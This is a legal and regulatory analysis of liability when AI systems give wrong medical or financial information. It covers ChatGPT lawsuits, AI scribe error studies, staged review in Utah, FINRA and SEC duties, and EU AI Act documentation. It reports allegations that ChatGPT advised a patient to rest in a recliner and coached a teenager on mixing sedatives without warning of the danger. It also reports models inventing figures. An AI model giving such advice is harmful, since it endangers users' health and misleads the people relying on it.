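The complaint makes eight claims. Four allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT badly or failed to warn about it, under both strict liability and negligence. The fifth alleges that OpenAI broke California's ban on practising medicine without a licence and AB 489, a newer law on AI. California courts presume negligence when a defendant breaks a safety law and causes the kind of injury that law was meant to prevent. The other three claims allege unfair competition, invasion of privacy, and negligence by Altman personally in rushing safety tests.

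Besides damages, Winters wants the chatbot built to refuse questions about diagnosis and treatment, and to end the conversation automatically when someone needs immediate medical help. Ending the conversation would be a poor remedy on its own, because Winters needed to be sent to hospital. He also wants the court to suspend ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, until independent auditors find it safe.

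OpenAI has so far responded mainly through the press. According to Quartz, its spokesperson told reporters that "ChatGPT is not a doctor", that the terms of service explain this, and that newer versions are better at recognising when someone needs professional care. The company also called it simplistic to treat chatbots as "the whole story behind people's medical decisions", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice*. It has since retired GPT-4o.

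The first of these arguments, that OpenAI did not foresee medical use, is hard to reconcile with its marketing. According to the complaint, OpenAI has said that over 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for medical advice. OpenAI has a better argument about warnings. Hansen, in *Florida Pastor Sues ChatGPT for Practicing Medicine Without a License*, writes that ChatGPT advised Winters to see a doctor only in an early conversation. But according to the complaint, ChatGPT also mentioned discussing his symptoms with a neurologist in June 2025 and taking medication "with a skilled provider".

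Causation may be the hardest part of the case. Winters's doctors concluded that the embolism developed because he moved so little, which would make the recliner advice a direct cause. But they also thought that smaller embolisms might have caused his earlier dizziness. If so, clots were already forming before he began resting in the recliner, and ChatGPT harmed him mainly by delaying his treatment. He would then have to show that doctors would probably have found the clots if he had gone to hospital in June. OpenAI will presumably point to the emergency staff who thought he was stable. Winters can reply that they saw him once, without a hospital scan, and that his symptoms continued for another five weeks.

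A jury could also find Winters partly at fault for ignoring the people who urged him to see a doctor. California law would reduce his damages by his share of the fault, so 30% fault would cut a $2 million award to $1.4 million.

Parts of the pleading need correcting. It seeks damages under provisions for the estates of people who have died, although Winters is alive, and its account of what consumers expect refers to delusions during a mental health crisis. His lawyers can probably amend both parts.

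OpenAI is also likely to argue that ChatGPT isn't a product. It has already made that argument in suits over a shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. California has grouped several suits over GPT-4o into one proceeding in San Francisco, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. If Winters's case joins them, one judge could decide whether ChatGPT is a product for many claimants.

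### The overdose suit and Florida's action

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student in California, died of an overdose in 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman on 12 May 2026. They allege that ChatGPT advised him to take Xanax, a sedative, for nausea caused by kratom, a supplement with opioid-like effects (ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son's drug-induced death*). It also allegedly suggested he could add Benadryl. Florida's complaint, which repeats the parents' account, alleges that ChatGPT never warned him the mixture could kill.

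The parents also allege that ChatGPT at first refused to discuss drug use with their son, but that an updated model began coaching him in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). If true, this helps their design claim considerably, because claimants often struggle to prove that a safer design was practical, and the parents could cite OpenAI's own earlier model as an example.

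OpenAI says that Nelson used a version that is no longer available and that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care. Withdrawing a model protects later users but doesn't defeat a claim about the old one. California generally bars claimants from using later safety improvements to prove negligence, though its supreme court allowed such evidence for a strict liability claim in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974).

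Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. The ten counts include deceptive trade practices and public nuisance, and the state seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Most of the complaint concerns violence, suicide and children's use of ChatGPT. The medical allegations are mainly about advertising. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI's social media posts promoted ChatGPT for managing healthcare without disclosing that it could be wrong. Among other remedies, the state seeks an order barring OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe (EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)).

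Florida has an easier task than Winters in one respect, because a state can usually act against misleading advertising without proving that a particular patient saw it, relied on it and was harmed.

All three cases are at an early stage, and none appears to have produced a ruling on whether OpenAI is liable for medical advice. Florida's case spent part of the summer in federal court before a judge returned it to state court (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). In late September the attorney general asked the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). Such an order would affect medical advice only indirectly.

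### Invented and missing content in clinical notes

The evidence on drafts for clinicians comes mostly from tests, not lawsuits. Asgari and colleagues (2025, npj Digital Medicine) had a language model write 450 notes from consultation transcripts, using 18 combinations of instructions and workflows. Doctors compared the notes with the transcripts sentence by sentence and graded an error as major if it could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

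| Error | Sentences checked | Errors found | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented content | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 |
| Omitted content | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 |

Inventions appeared in 1.47% of sentences, and the average note had 29 sentences. If the inventions had fallen at random, about 35% of the notes would have contained at least one. Omissions were more worrying because they accounted for 77% of the major errors, which are those that could affect a patient's care. A hospital that checked only for invented content would have missed most of these major errors.

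These rates come from a series of experiments, not a finished product. Asgari and colleagues report that better instructions and workflows brought the rate of major errors below published rates for notes written by people. Several of the researchers worked for Tortus, a company that sells an AI scribe, so it would be useful for others to repeat the test.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of two commercial scribes with 238 physicians. The physicians said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", and there was one mild safety event. These findings are fairly reassuring, but they depend on what busy doctors noticed.

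Ontario's tests are less reassuring, because 12 of 20 AI scribes recorded the wrong drug, which Asgari's reviewers would normally have graded as a major error. But 12 of 20 is the share of systems that made the error, not the share of notes that contained it, so it can't be compared with the percentages above.

### What the clinician and the developer owe

A doctor who signs an AI-drafted note adopts it as their own record. The usual standard of care applies and probably includes checking drugs, doses, allergies and examination findings before signing. The next clinician can usually rely on the record unless something in it looks odd.

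Common practice is good evidence of what is reasonable, but not every jurisdiction treats it as conclusive. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords held that English courts may reject a body of medical opinion that has no logical basis. If doctors at a hospital routinely signed AI drafts without reading them, a court could find them all careless. Many American states give more weight to custom.

The developer may try to invoke the **learned intermediary doctrine**, under which American makers of prescription drugs and medical devices normally meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. The reasoning is that the doctor knows the patient and can weigh the risk. Courts have not settled whether the doctrine covers software that drafts notes.

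Even if the doctrine applies, the warning has to be adequate, which probably means stating known faults, such as how often the scribe substituted one drug name for another in tests. Because the doctrine concerns warnings, it would not normally excuse a defective design. It does not help OpenAI in *Winters*, because no doctor stood between ChatGPT and the patient.

### Why review fails when drafts are usually right

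Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 simulated patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors on average, and they sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

More than a fifth of the drafts in that experiment were wrong, and reviewers may do worse when errors are rarer. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Reading a note is a different task, but doctors who rarely find a mistake may relax in the same way.

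A better drafting tool can leave more errors in the record if doctors check its drafts less carefully. Suppose 2% of drafts contain a major error and doctors catch 80% of these errors, so 0.4% of signed notes are wrong. If the developer halves the error rate to 1% but doctors then catch only half of the errors, 0.5% of signed notes are wrong.

Doctors also have little to check the draft against. They can compare a recorded dose with the prescription, but for most of the conversation they have only their memory, which fades over an afternoon of appointments. An omission is even harder to catch, because nothing on the page shows that something is missing. The hospital bought the scribe to save time, and careful checking uses up some of that time.

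A hospital can reduce these problems by linking each drug, allergy and examination finding to the matching passage of the recording. It can also put known errors into practice drafts and measure what share its doctors catch. It needs that figure as much as it needs the figure for the software.

### California's labelling laws

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. They must state in each message that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human being. The notice must appear at the beginning of a letter or email and stay visible throughout an online chat. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt.

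AB 3030 also exempts messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed from its requirement to disclose the use of AI. The exemption makes sense only if the review works. The drafts in Biro's experiment were the kind of message AB 3030 covers. If doctors missed the same errors in practice, patients would receive wrong advice with no sign that AI had written it. AB 3030 regulates healthcare providers, so it does not apply to ChatGPT's own conversations with the public.

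AB 489 applies to developers. Since 1 January 2026 it has banned terms in AI systems and their advertisements that imply a licensed human professional is providing the care or advice. A chatbot that called itself "Dr Lee" would be an obvious breach.

Winters relies on this law, and Nelson's parents make a similar claim, but the law took effect after the events in both cases. Winters also argues that ChatGPT implied it had a licence by giving confident diagnoses, but the law covers the use of particular terms, letters and phrases. The older ban on practising medicine without a licence gives him a better argument because it was already in force in 2025. A court would still have to decide whether a company practises medicine when its software answers a question.

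Like the EU's disclosure rules, neither AB 3030 nor AB 489 sets a standard of accuracy.

### Staged review in Utah

Another approach is to give a system one narrow task and reduce supervision as evidence of its reliability accumulates. *Medication counseling with large language models* (Sabel, Wingren and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that advises pharmacy customers in Finland about emergency contraceptive pills. The researchers divided the conversation into 35 goals and sub-goals, and the system checks a database for allergies, illnesses and medicines that make a pill unsuitable. The language model matches what customers say to the database's terms. For example, it has to recognise coeliac disease as a "severe malabsorption disorder" and ask someone with asthma whether they take glucocorticoids. The prototype could still skip steps, so the researchers recommend starting with a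 human supervisor and reducing supervision as the system proves reliable.

Since 5 October 2026, a state-approved pilot in Utah has let an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the system's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

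The rule of three, explained earlier, shows what each stage can detect. An error here is any prescription that a careful doctor would have refused to approve. The table assumes one prescription per patient, a weekly sample of 20 and, for now, a reviewer who spots every error.

| Stage | Prescriptions reviewed | If the reviewer finds no errors, the true rate is probably below | Chance of finding at least one error if the true rate is 1% |
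|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | 100 | 3.0% | 63% |
| Review afterwards | 400 | 0.7% | 98% |
| First two stages together | 500 | 0.6% | 99% |
| One weekly sample | 20 | 14% | 18% |

The first stage protects patients well but provides limited evidence. A system that got one prescription in 100 wrong would have a 37% chance of passing without an error. The second stage provides much more evidence, but the physician reviews the prescriptions after patients have received them. At a 1% error rate, about four of those 400 patients would get the wrong prescription.

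The weekly sample is best at catching a sudden rise in the error rate. If an update pushed the rate to 10%, a sample of 20 would have an 88% chance of including at least one error in the first week. At a steady 1%, it would take about 15 weeks to have a 95% chance of finding an error, and at 0.1% it would take nearly three years.

Real reviewers miss some errors. If the physician catches only a third of them, as the doctors in Biro's experiment did, finding no errors in 500 prescriptions would show only that the true error rate is probably below 1.8%. Nolla's reviewers may do better because they consider only a short list of drugs and a single condition. The state could test this by giving them some prescriptions it knows to be wrong.

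The overall rate can also hide a danger to a small group. Suppose the list includes a retinoid, a type of acne treatment that doctors generally avoid in pregnancy, and that 2% of patients are pregnant. The first 500 patients would include only about ten who are pregnant. Even if all ten received suitable prescriptions, the system could still be getting as many as a quarter of such cases wrong. Testing the system on a few hundred simulated pregnant patients before the pilot would be better than waiting for enough real ones.

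The staged plan also shifts responsibility toward Nolla. A physician who approves a prescription in advance owes the patient a duty of care and can stop an error. Once weekly sampling begins, most patients will receive a prescription that no physician has read. In those cases, Nolla could no longer argue that a doctor should have caught the mistake, and its position would be closer to OpenAI's in *Winters*. Unlike OpenAI, however, Nolla chose the condition and the drugs in advance, so it could test for nearly every mistake its system can make.

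## Financial use: customer communications, advice and supervision

Suppose an AI system gives a fund's annual fee as 0.2% when the prospectus states 1.2%, as in the earlier example. In the United States, the duty this breaches depends on who uses the number: a brokerage firm whose chatbot gives it to a customer, an adviser who relies on it when recommending the fund, or the fund company that prints it in its prospectus. The uses also differ in what someone must have known, or failed to check, before anyone is liable.

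### The fee in a customer chat

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a non-profit body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms, under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA holds firms responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI system wrote them.

FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public*, the main rule, contains two relevant bans. A firm may not make a false or misleading statement in any communication, and it may not distribute a communication that it "knows or has reason to know" contains an untrue statement of a material fact. Only the ban on distribution mentions a state of mind. A firm whose own chatbot wrongly states a fee of 0.2% has probably *made* the statement, so on the rule's wording FINRA would not have to show that anyone knew the figure was wrong.

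FINRA lets firms link to further explanation but not use a link to correct a message that is false on its face, so adding a link to the prospectus would not fix a false message. Air Canada lost on a similar argument, that its chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy.

A chatbot can also mislead by quoting an accurate fee. A fund that normally charges 1.2% may be waiving most of its fee for a year, so investors currently pay 0.2%. A firm that presents a mutual fund's performance must give the full expense ratio as well as any reduced one, and explain whether the waiver is voluntary and how long it lasts. A checker that compared "0.2%" with the prospectus might mark the claim as supported even if the chatbot had left out the full ratio and the terms of the waiver.

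Rule 2210 treats a written message to 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days as correspondence, and a message to more than 25 as a retail communication. A qualified senior employee must normally approve a retail communication before the firm uses it, with exceptions such as material that neither recommends nor promotes anything. These categories are hard to apply to a chatbot. If it tells 40 customers about the same fee in slightly different words, it is unclear whether the firm has sent 40 pieces of correspondence or one retail communication. FINRA has said only that the category depends on the nature and number of the recipients. A firm can't approve a chatbot's answer before it is written, but a cautious firm could approve a fixed statement of each fund's fee and have the chatbot reproduce it word for word.

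### The fee in a recommendation

Stricter duties apply when a chatbot or a human broker recommends that a retail customer buy a fund. The SEC's *Regulation Best Interest* (2019) requires brokers to understand and consider the potential costs of what they recommend, and to have a reasonable basis for believing that the recommendation is in the customer's best interest. A broker who mistakenly believes that the fund's fee is 0.2% has not understood its cost.

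Whether that is a breach depends on how the broker got the figure. The SEC judges recommendations objectively, on the facts at the time of the recommendation, so a broker who read the current prospectus is safe if the fund raises its fee a month later. Copying 0.2% from an AI summary without opening the prospectus leaves the broker in a much weaker position. The fund might still suit the customer at 1.2%, because the SEC does not require brokers to recommend the cheapest option, but the broker would struggle to show a reasonable basis for a recommendation that relied on the low fee.

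SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, says in its summary *Regulation Best Interest* that the regulation's disclosure duty has a negligence standard. A charge of inadequate disclosure therefore does not require proof of intent to deceive, and a firm can answer it by showing that it took reasonable care.

Investment advisers, whose main business is giving advice for a fee, owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which requires them to put the client's interests first. According to the law firm Stradley (2019), this duty means that an adviser should investigate an investment well enough to avoid relying on materially inaccurate or incomplete information, and should examine its cost.

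The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) states that negligence is enough to violate section 206(2) of the Advisers Act, while section 206(1) requires *scienter*. Scienter means an intention to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness. An adviser who pasted in the 0.2% figure without reading it risks a negligence case under section 206(2), but one who saw 1.2% in the prospectus and sent the lower figure anyway risks the more serious charge under section 206(1).

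### The fee in the fund's own prospectus

If the fund company uses AI to draft its prospectus and 0.2% ends up in the fee table, investors may be able to sue under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. That section covers material misstatements in the registration statement, the document a company files before selling securities to the public. The fund is liable even for an innocent mistake. Its directors and underwriters can avoid liability by proving they investigated reasonably, which would be difficult if nobody compared the draft with the fund's actual charges.

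Most other company filings come under the SEC's Rule 10b-5, the general ban on securities fraud. A claim under the rule requires scienter. The Supreme Court held in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) that negligence is not enough, though lower courts accept recklessness. A court would look at what the people who prepared and approved the filing knew. If an AI system wrote that quarterly revenue was $520 million when the accounts showed $480 million, and the finance team missed the error, the claim should fail. The claim would be much stronger if an accountant had pointed out the difference and the chief financial officer had filed the report anyway.

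The case is harder when a company knows its tool invents figures and files the tool's drafts without checking them against the accounts. Investors could fairly call that reckless, but the company would reply that it was only careless.

| Rule | State of mind required | Can the investor sue under it? |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 2210 | None for making a false statement; "knows or has reason to know" for distributing one | Generally no; FINRA disciplines the firm |
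| Regulation Best Interest | No intent; an objective test, with negligence for disclosure | No |
| Advisers Act, section 206 | Negligence under 206(2), scienter under 206(1) | Not for damages; a client may be able to cancel the contract and recover fees |
| Securities Act, section 11 | None for the company that issued the securities | Yes |
| Rule 10b-5 | Scienter | Yes |

A customer can't claim damages under the rules that are easiest to breach by accident, except section 11. The customer can still sue for negligence or breach of contract, within the limits on recovering financial loss described earlier, and cite the broken rule as evidence of carelessness.

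### What FINRA asks of firms that use generative AI

FINRA published its 2026 oversight report on 9 December 2025, with a separate section on generative AI. FINRA states that the report creates no new requirements or interpretations, and that firms need not adopt any practice in it that goes beyond existing rules. Ignoring such a practice does not itself break a rule, but an examiner may well ask what the firm did instead.

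*FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a summary by the law firm Debevoise, quotes FINRA's definition of a hallucination as information that is "inaccurate or misleading, yet is presented as factual information". This is narrower than an unsupported claim because it excludes statements that happen to be true. For example, if a chatbot quoted a fee from last year's prospectus, the definition would cover the statement only if the fee had since changed.

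FINRA encourages firms to test their systems for accuracy, reliability, privacy and data integrity. Debevoise suggests doing this before launch and again as the model or its use changes. FINRA also wants firms to consider a formal approval process that involves both business and technology staff, and to document a tool throughout its life. Once a tool is in use, firms should consider:

- reviewing prompts and outputs over time;
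- keeping logs of both;
- recording which version of the model they used and when;
- having people check regularly for errors and bias.

The logs make the other steps much more useful. If a customer complains about the 0.2%, the firm can look up the question, the answer and the model version. If it has also kept the retrieved documents, it can tell whether the chatbot invented the fee or copied it from an old prospectus. It can then search for everyone else who asked about that fund and send them a correction.

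Several of these practices follow from rules that firms already had to obey. In *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024), which also created no new requirements, FINRA reminded firms to evaluate AI tools before using them. It explained that its rules apply to tools bought from other companies, including AI features in products the firm already has. If a software update adds a drafting assistant to a firm's email program, the firm therefore has a new tool to evaluate. Firms that use AI to supervise staff, for example by screening their emails, need procedures that deal with the model's accuracy. The next section covers SR 26-2, the separate guidance for banks on testing models.

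### Which prompts and answers a firm must keep

Firms must keep records of what their chatbots tell customers. *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* (Plyler, 2025) explains that the exact duties to review and retain an answer depend on whether it counts as correspondence, a retail communication or an institutional communication.

The law on employees' own exchanges with AI is less clear. SEC Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to preserve communications relating to their "business as such". In *AI Prompts and Responses*, Diamond and Sheridan imagine a compliance officer who uses a personal ChatGPT account to draft a supervisory procedure. The procedure proves inadequate, and FINRA asks who wrote it. The officer admits using ChatGPT but has kept neither the prompts nor the answers.

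The officer could argue that typing a prompt is like entering a search query or a spreadsheet command, neither of which is normally a communication. The officer could also argue that drafting a compliance policy is not the firm's business "as such". But in February 2026 a federal court in Illinois rejected a similar argument about text messages, some of which concerned compliance matters.

On the other side, Diamond and Sheridan suggest that a prompt is an indirect message to the AI company's employees. That seems strained, because those employees will never see most prompts. A better argument is that the rule exists to let regulators find out how a firm made its decisions, which the exchange with ChatGPT shows. Neither the SEC nor FINRA has settled the question. Diamond and Sheridan think large SEC penalties are unlikely under the current administration, but advise cautious firms to limit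 staff to approved tools that save prompts and answers. This is sensible because the records could also show that an employee checked the AI's figure before using it.

### Agents and the 2027 report

FINRA's next report came out on 7 December 2026. Almazora (2026) reports in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* that 25% of member firms have told FINRA they use generative AI, double the previous year's figure. The true share may be higher, because a firm might not think to report an AI feature inside a product it already used.

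The report also warns that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement, can compound hallucinated errors. An agent that misreads the fund's fee as 0.2% might rank the fund first in a comparison, draft a recommendation on that basis and prepare an order. Someone who reviewed only the recommendation would find that it followed correctly from the comparison.

Errors also accumulate over a long task. If each step has an independent 2% chance of introducing an error and nothing corrects the errors, a ten-step task has an 18% chance of containing at least one. A firm that has tested each step separately could therefore badly overestimate the reliability of the whole task.

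FINRA's suggested safeguards mostly limit the damage an error can do. They include narrow access to the firm's systems, no access to trading, payments or account changes, detailed activity logs, and clear authority to shut an agent down. An agent without access to trading could still recommend the wrong fund, but a person would have to place the order. If that person first checked the fund's fee against the prospectus, they would catch the error before it cost the customer anything.

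### How models do on financial questions

*Expect the Unexpected* (Kamble, Russak and colleagues, 2025) tested how 24 models answered questions about a company's annual report when the question or the document was faulty. Some questions were misspelt, incomplete or phrased by a non-expert. In other cases the document was damaged, irrelevant or missing, so the right response was often to decline. OpenAI's o3-mini handled faulty inputs best but invented information in 41% of the tested cases. Palmyra-Fin was best at declining to answer without support but handled faulty inputs less well, failing to give robust answers in 17% of cases. The comparison between the two models needs some caution because the researchers work for Writer, which makes Palmyra-Fin, and another language model graded the answers. Both models are now old, but the test design is still a good one for a brokerage firm to copy,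 because customers misspell fund names and document searches fail.

Vals AI's *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025) set a harder task, with 537 expert-written questions of the kind a junior analyst might research. The models could search the web and the SEC's database of company filings. The best model tested, OpenAI's o3, got 46.8% right. In February 2026 Anthropic reported about 61% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the models released since then are considerably more capable. These scores can't be converted into unsupported-claim rates, because a model can also fail by leaving something out or giving up.

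In November 2025 the British consumer group Which? asked six AI tools 40 questions about money, law, health and travel. The tools' overall scores, which also covered qualities such as clarity and usefulness, ranged from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity. In one question, Which? asked how to invest an annual ISA allowance of £25,000, although the limit for these tax-free accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both missed the mistake, so a customer who followed their advice could have paid in too much.

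None of these tests used a firm's own chatbot connected to its own fund data. Such a chatbot might do much better on fees, or much worse if the data were out of date.

### Bank chatbots and the UK Consumer Duty

FINRA's rules cover brokerage, not ordinary banking. American banks are instead subject to a federal ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, and a regulator can prove deception without showing that the bank intended it. In a 2023 report, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned banks that wrong answers from chatbots could break consumer protection law. The bureau has cut back its enforcement since 2025, so it is now less likely to act on that warning.

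The UK Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) Consumer Duty, which took effect in July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, avoid causing them foreseeable harm, and give them information they can understand and use to make decisions. Firms must also monitor the results. The Duty applies to a chatbot just as it does to a leaflet or a branch employee.

The standard is what a prudent firm would reasonably do, so one misquoted fee is not automatically a breach. A bank would struggle to defend a chatbot that it had never tested against the current fee schedule, or one that kept misquoting the fee after customers complained. The Duty doesn't set a maximum error rate, and a low average rate may not be enough if the errors fall mainly on the customers least able to spot them.

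Customers can't sue for a breach of the Consumer Duty itself. They can complain free of charge to the Financial Ombudsman Service, whose decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it. For investments, an older FCA rule requires communications to be fair, clear and not misleading, and individuals can sue over a breach that causes them loss. That right does not apply if the firm took reasonable steps to comply, so the outcome could depend on the bank's testing records.

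The FCA said in September 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing ones. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised this as a "wait-and-see" approach and asked the FCA to publish guidance on AI and consumer protection by the end of the year. The committee had a point, because a bank can work out from the Consumer Duty that it must test its chatbot, but not how often to test it or how many errors it may tolerate.

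### Why there are few reported judgments

Courts have published well over a thousand decisions about invented legal citations, but very few about false financial claims by AI. There are several plausible explanations, some better supported than others.

The best-supported explanation is that most firms have used AI internally. FINRA surveyed firms and found that they had started with internal processes and finding information, and that they most often used AI to summarise documents and extract information from them. A false fee in an internal summary harms a customer only if an employee repeats it, and the dispute may then appear to be about an ordinary human mistake. This explanation will weaken as more firms adopt AI and use it to communicate with customers directly. It also does not account for banks, many of which have had customer chatbots for years.

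Arbitration probably hides some disputes. Brokerage contracts usually require customers to take claims to arbitration, and FINRA runs the main forum. It publishes the awards, but arbitrators generally don't have to give reasons unless both sides ask for them. An award for "misrepresentation" might therefore not mention that a chatbot was involved. AI cases could go unnoticed under these rules, but the rules are not evidence that any exist.

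The argument from small losses is based on arithmetic rather than data about AI claims. An extra $500 a year on a $50,000 investment would pay for only a few hours of a lawyer's time. FINRA has a simplified procedure for claims of up to $50,000, usually decided on documents alone, but even that takes effort. Many customers will never compare the chatbot's figure with what they paid. Small losses are a less convincing explanation when thousands of people receive the same wrong answer, because they could combine their claims. FINRA's rules keep class actions out of arbitration, so such a suit would normally go to court, where it would be public.

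As SIFMA notes, Regulation Best Interest creates no new right for customers to sue, and the same is generally true of FINRA's own rules, so a breach may lead to a regulator's examination or a settlement instead of a judgment. SEC cases about companies' exaggerated claims for their AI are more visible, but they don't concern the information customers received from it.

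## When error rates must go into a regulatory filing or audit file

Few companies have to report how often their AI systems make unsupported claims. Whether a company must record or disclose any error rate depends mainly on what its system is for. It can find out by asking five questions about each rule:

1. Does the system belong to a class that the rule regulates?
2. Does the rule require performance figures?
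3. Must the figures measure grounding, or only accuracy?
4. Who receives the figures?
5. What events require an update?

| Regime | Systems covered | Performance figures | Grounding or accuracy | Who receives them | What triggers an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "High-risk" systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Required | Accuracy | Deployers, authorities and, for some uses, the public | Any change that makes the file out of date |
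| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Software that counts as a medical device | Required in most submissions | Performance in the intended use | The FDA, users and, in summary, the public | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
| US health-record certification | Predictive tools in certified record software, until 28 December 2026 | Required | Accuracy and fairness | Hospitals and clinics | The developer's regular reviews |
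| US bank guidance (SR 26-2) | Statistical models, but not generative AI | Recommended | Accuracy | Bank staff, and examiners who ask | Changes in the model, its data or its use |
| China's security filing | Generative AI services for the public | Required | Mainly banned content | The internet regulator | An important model update |

None of these regimes explicitly requires a rate of unsupported claims. Only China's filing has a fixed pass mark. Under technical requirements first issued in 2024, providers check at least 1,000 answers by hand, and at least 90% must pass. Most of the test concerns banned content, but inaccuracy can also count against some services, such as those that provide medical information.

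A law firm's research tool, a bank's customer chatbot and a typical AI scribe usually fall outside all the American and European rules in the table.

### Which systems are high-risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act limits its main documentation duties to high-risk systems. Most of these duties fall on the developer, which the Act calls the provider.

| Field | High-risk | Normally outside |
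|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Medical device software that an independent body must assess before sale; emergency triage | An AI scribe that only records the consultation |
| Credit | Scoring an individual's creditworthiness | Fraud detection; a chatbot that explains loan terms |
| Insurance | Assessing risk and setting prices for an individual's life or health cover | Motor and home insurance |
| Courts | Helping judges to research or interpret facts and law; similar uses in arbitration | A law firm's research tool |

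The research tool is not high-risk because lawyers are not judicial authorities. But the category depends on the system's intended purpose, so the same software would normally be high-risk if its developer sold it to judges. A court that adopted a tool sold only for law firms could take on the developer's duties.

In that situation, an amendment passed in July 2026 would require the original developer to tell the court about "known limitations and failure modes". The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lifts this duty if the developer has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. Many developers will probably add such a prohibition to their terms.

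The Act also exempts some systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task and pose no significant risk. Software that sorts court documents by date would qualify. A developer would have a weak case for calling a tool that summarises evidence for a judge preparatory, because an invented fact in the summary could change the judgment. The exemption never applies to systems that profile individuals, so credit scoring will rarely qualify.

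### What the developer of a high-risk system must write down

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout the system's life. In the instructions for use, the developer must declare the accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe circumstances that could reduce accuracy or endanger people.

Annex IV lists the contents of a longer technical file. The file includes test methods and data, signed and dated test reports, expected accuracy overall and for particular groups of people, and foreseeable unintended outcomes. The developer must also explain why the metrics it chose suit the system.

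The requirement to justify the choice of metrics is the best basis for making developers report whether sources support a system's answers, as well as whether the answers are right. Suppose a research tool for judges reaches the right conclusion on 95% of test questions, but 12% of its answers cite a decision that doesn't support the conclusion. A developer that declared only the 95% would have reported an accuracy level, as Article 15 requires, but it would still have to explain in the technical file why a metric that ignores citations suits a legal research tool. Technical standards may eventually specify the metrics, but the European standards bodies have been slow to produce them, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives as one reason the deadlines moved.

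Deployers receive the instructions. Authorities can demand the technical file, and the independent body sees it when assessing a medical device. For most uses that the Act lists individually, such as credit scoring, the developer must also put the instructions in a public EU database. A rejected borrower's lawyer could therefore look up the declared accuracy. Small and medium-sized developers may fill in a simplified form, and the 2026 amendments extend that option to companies with fewer than 750 employees that also meet a financial limit.

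The developer must keep the file up to date, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. The file must include a plan for monitoring the system after launch. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the plan, only three months before the first deadline for high-risk systems.

#### The dates after the 2026 amendments

Articles 13 and 15 do not yet bind any developer. For the individually listed uses, including credit, insurance and courts, these duties start on 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026. For medical devices and other regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027.

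Systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. So a lender could launch a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and run it for years without declaring its accuracy under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whatever their age.

Makers of medical software may eventually have fewer duties under the AI Act. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equal or better protection, and it can then limit the corresponding AI Act requirements, including those on accuracy and technical files. Makers of medical devices would still have to produce clinical evidence under device law.

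Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has separately required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request. The Act does not require those evaluations to measure hallucination.

### When American medical software needs FDA evidence

The FDA requires performance evidence only for software that counts as a medical device. In 2016 Congress excluded some tools that support clinical decisions, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. To qualify for the exclusion, a tool must meet four conditions:

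- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

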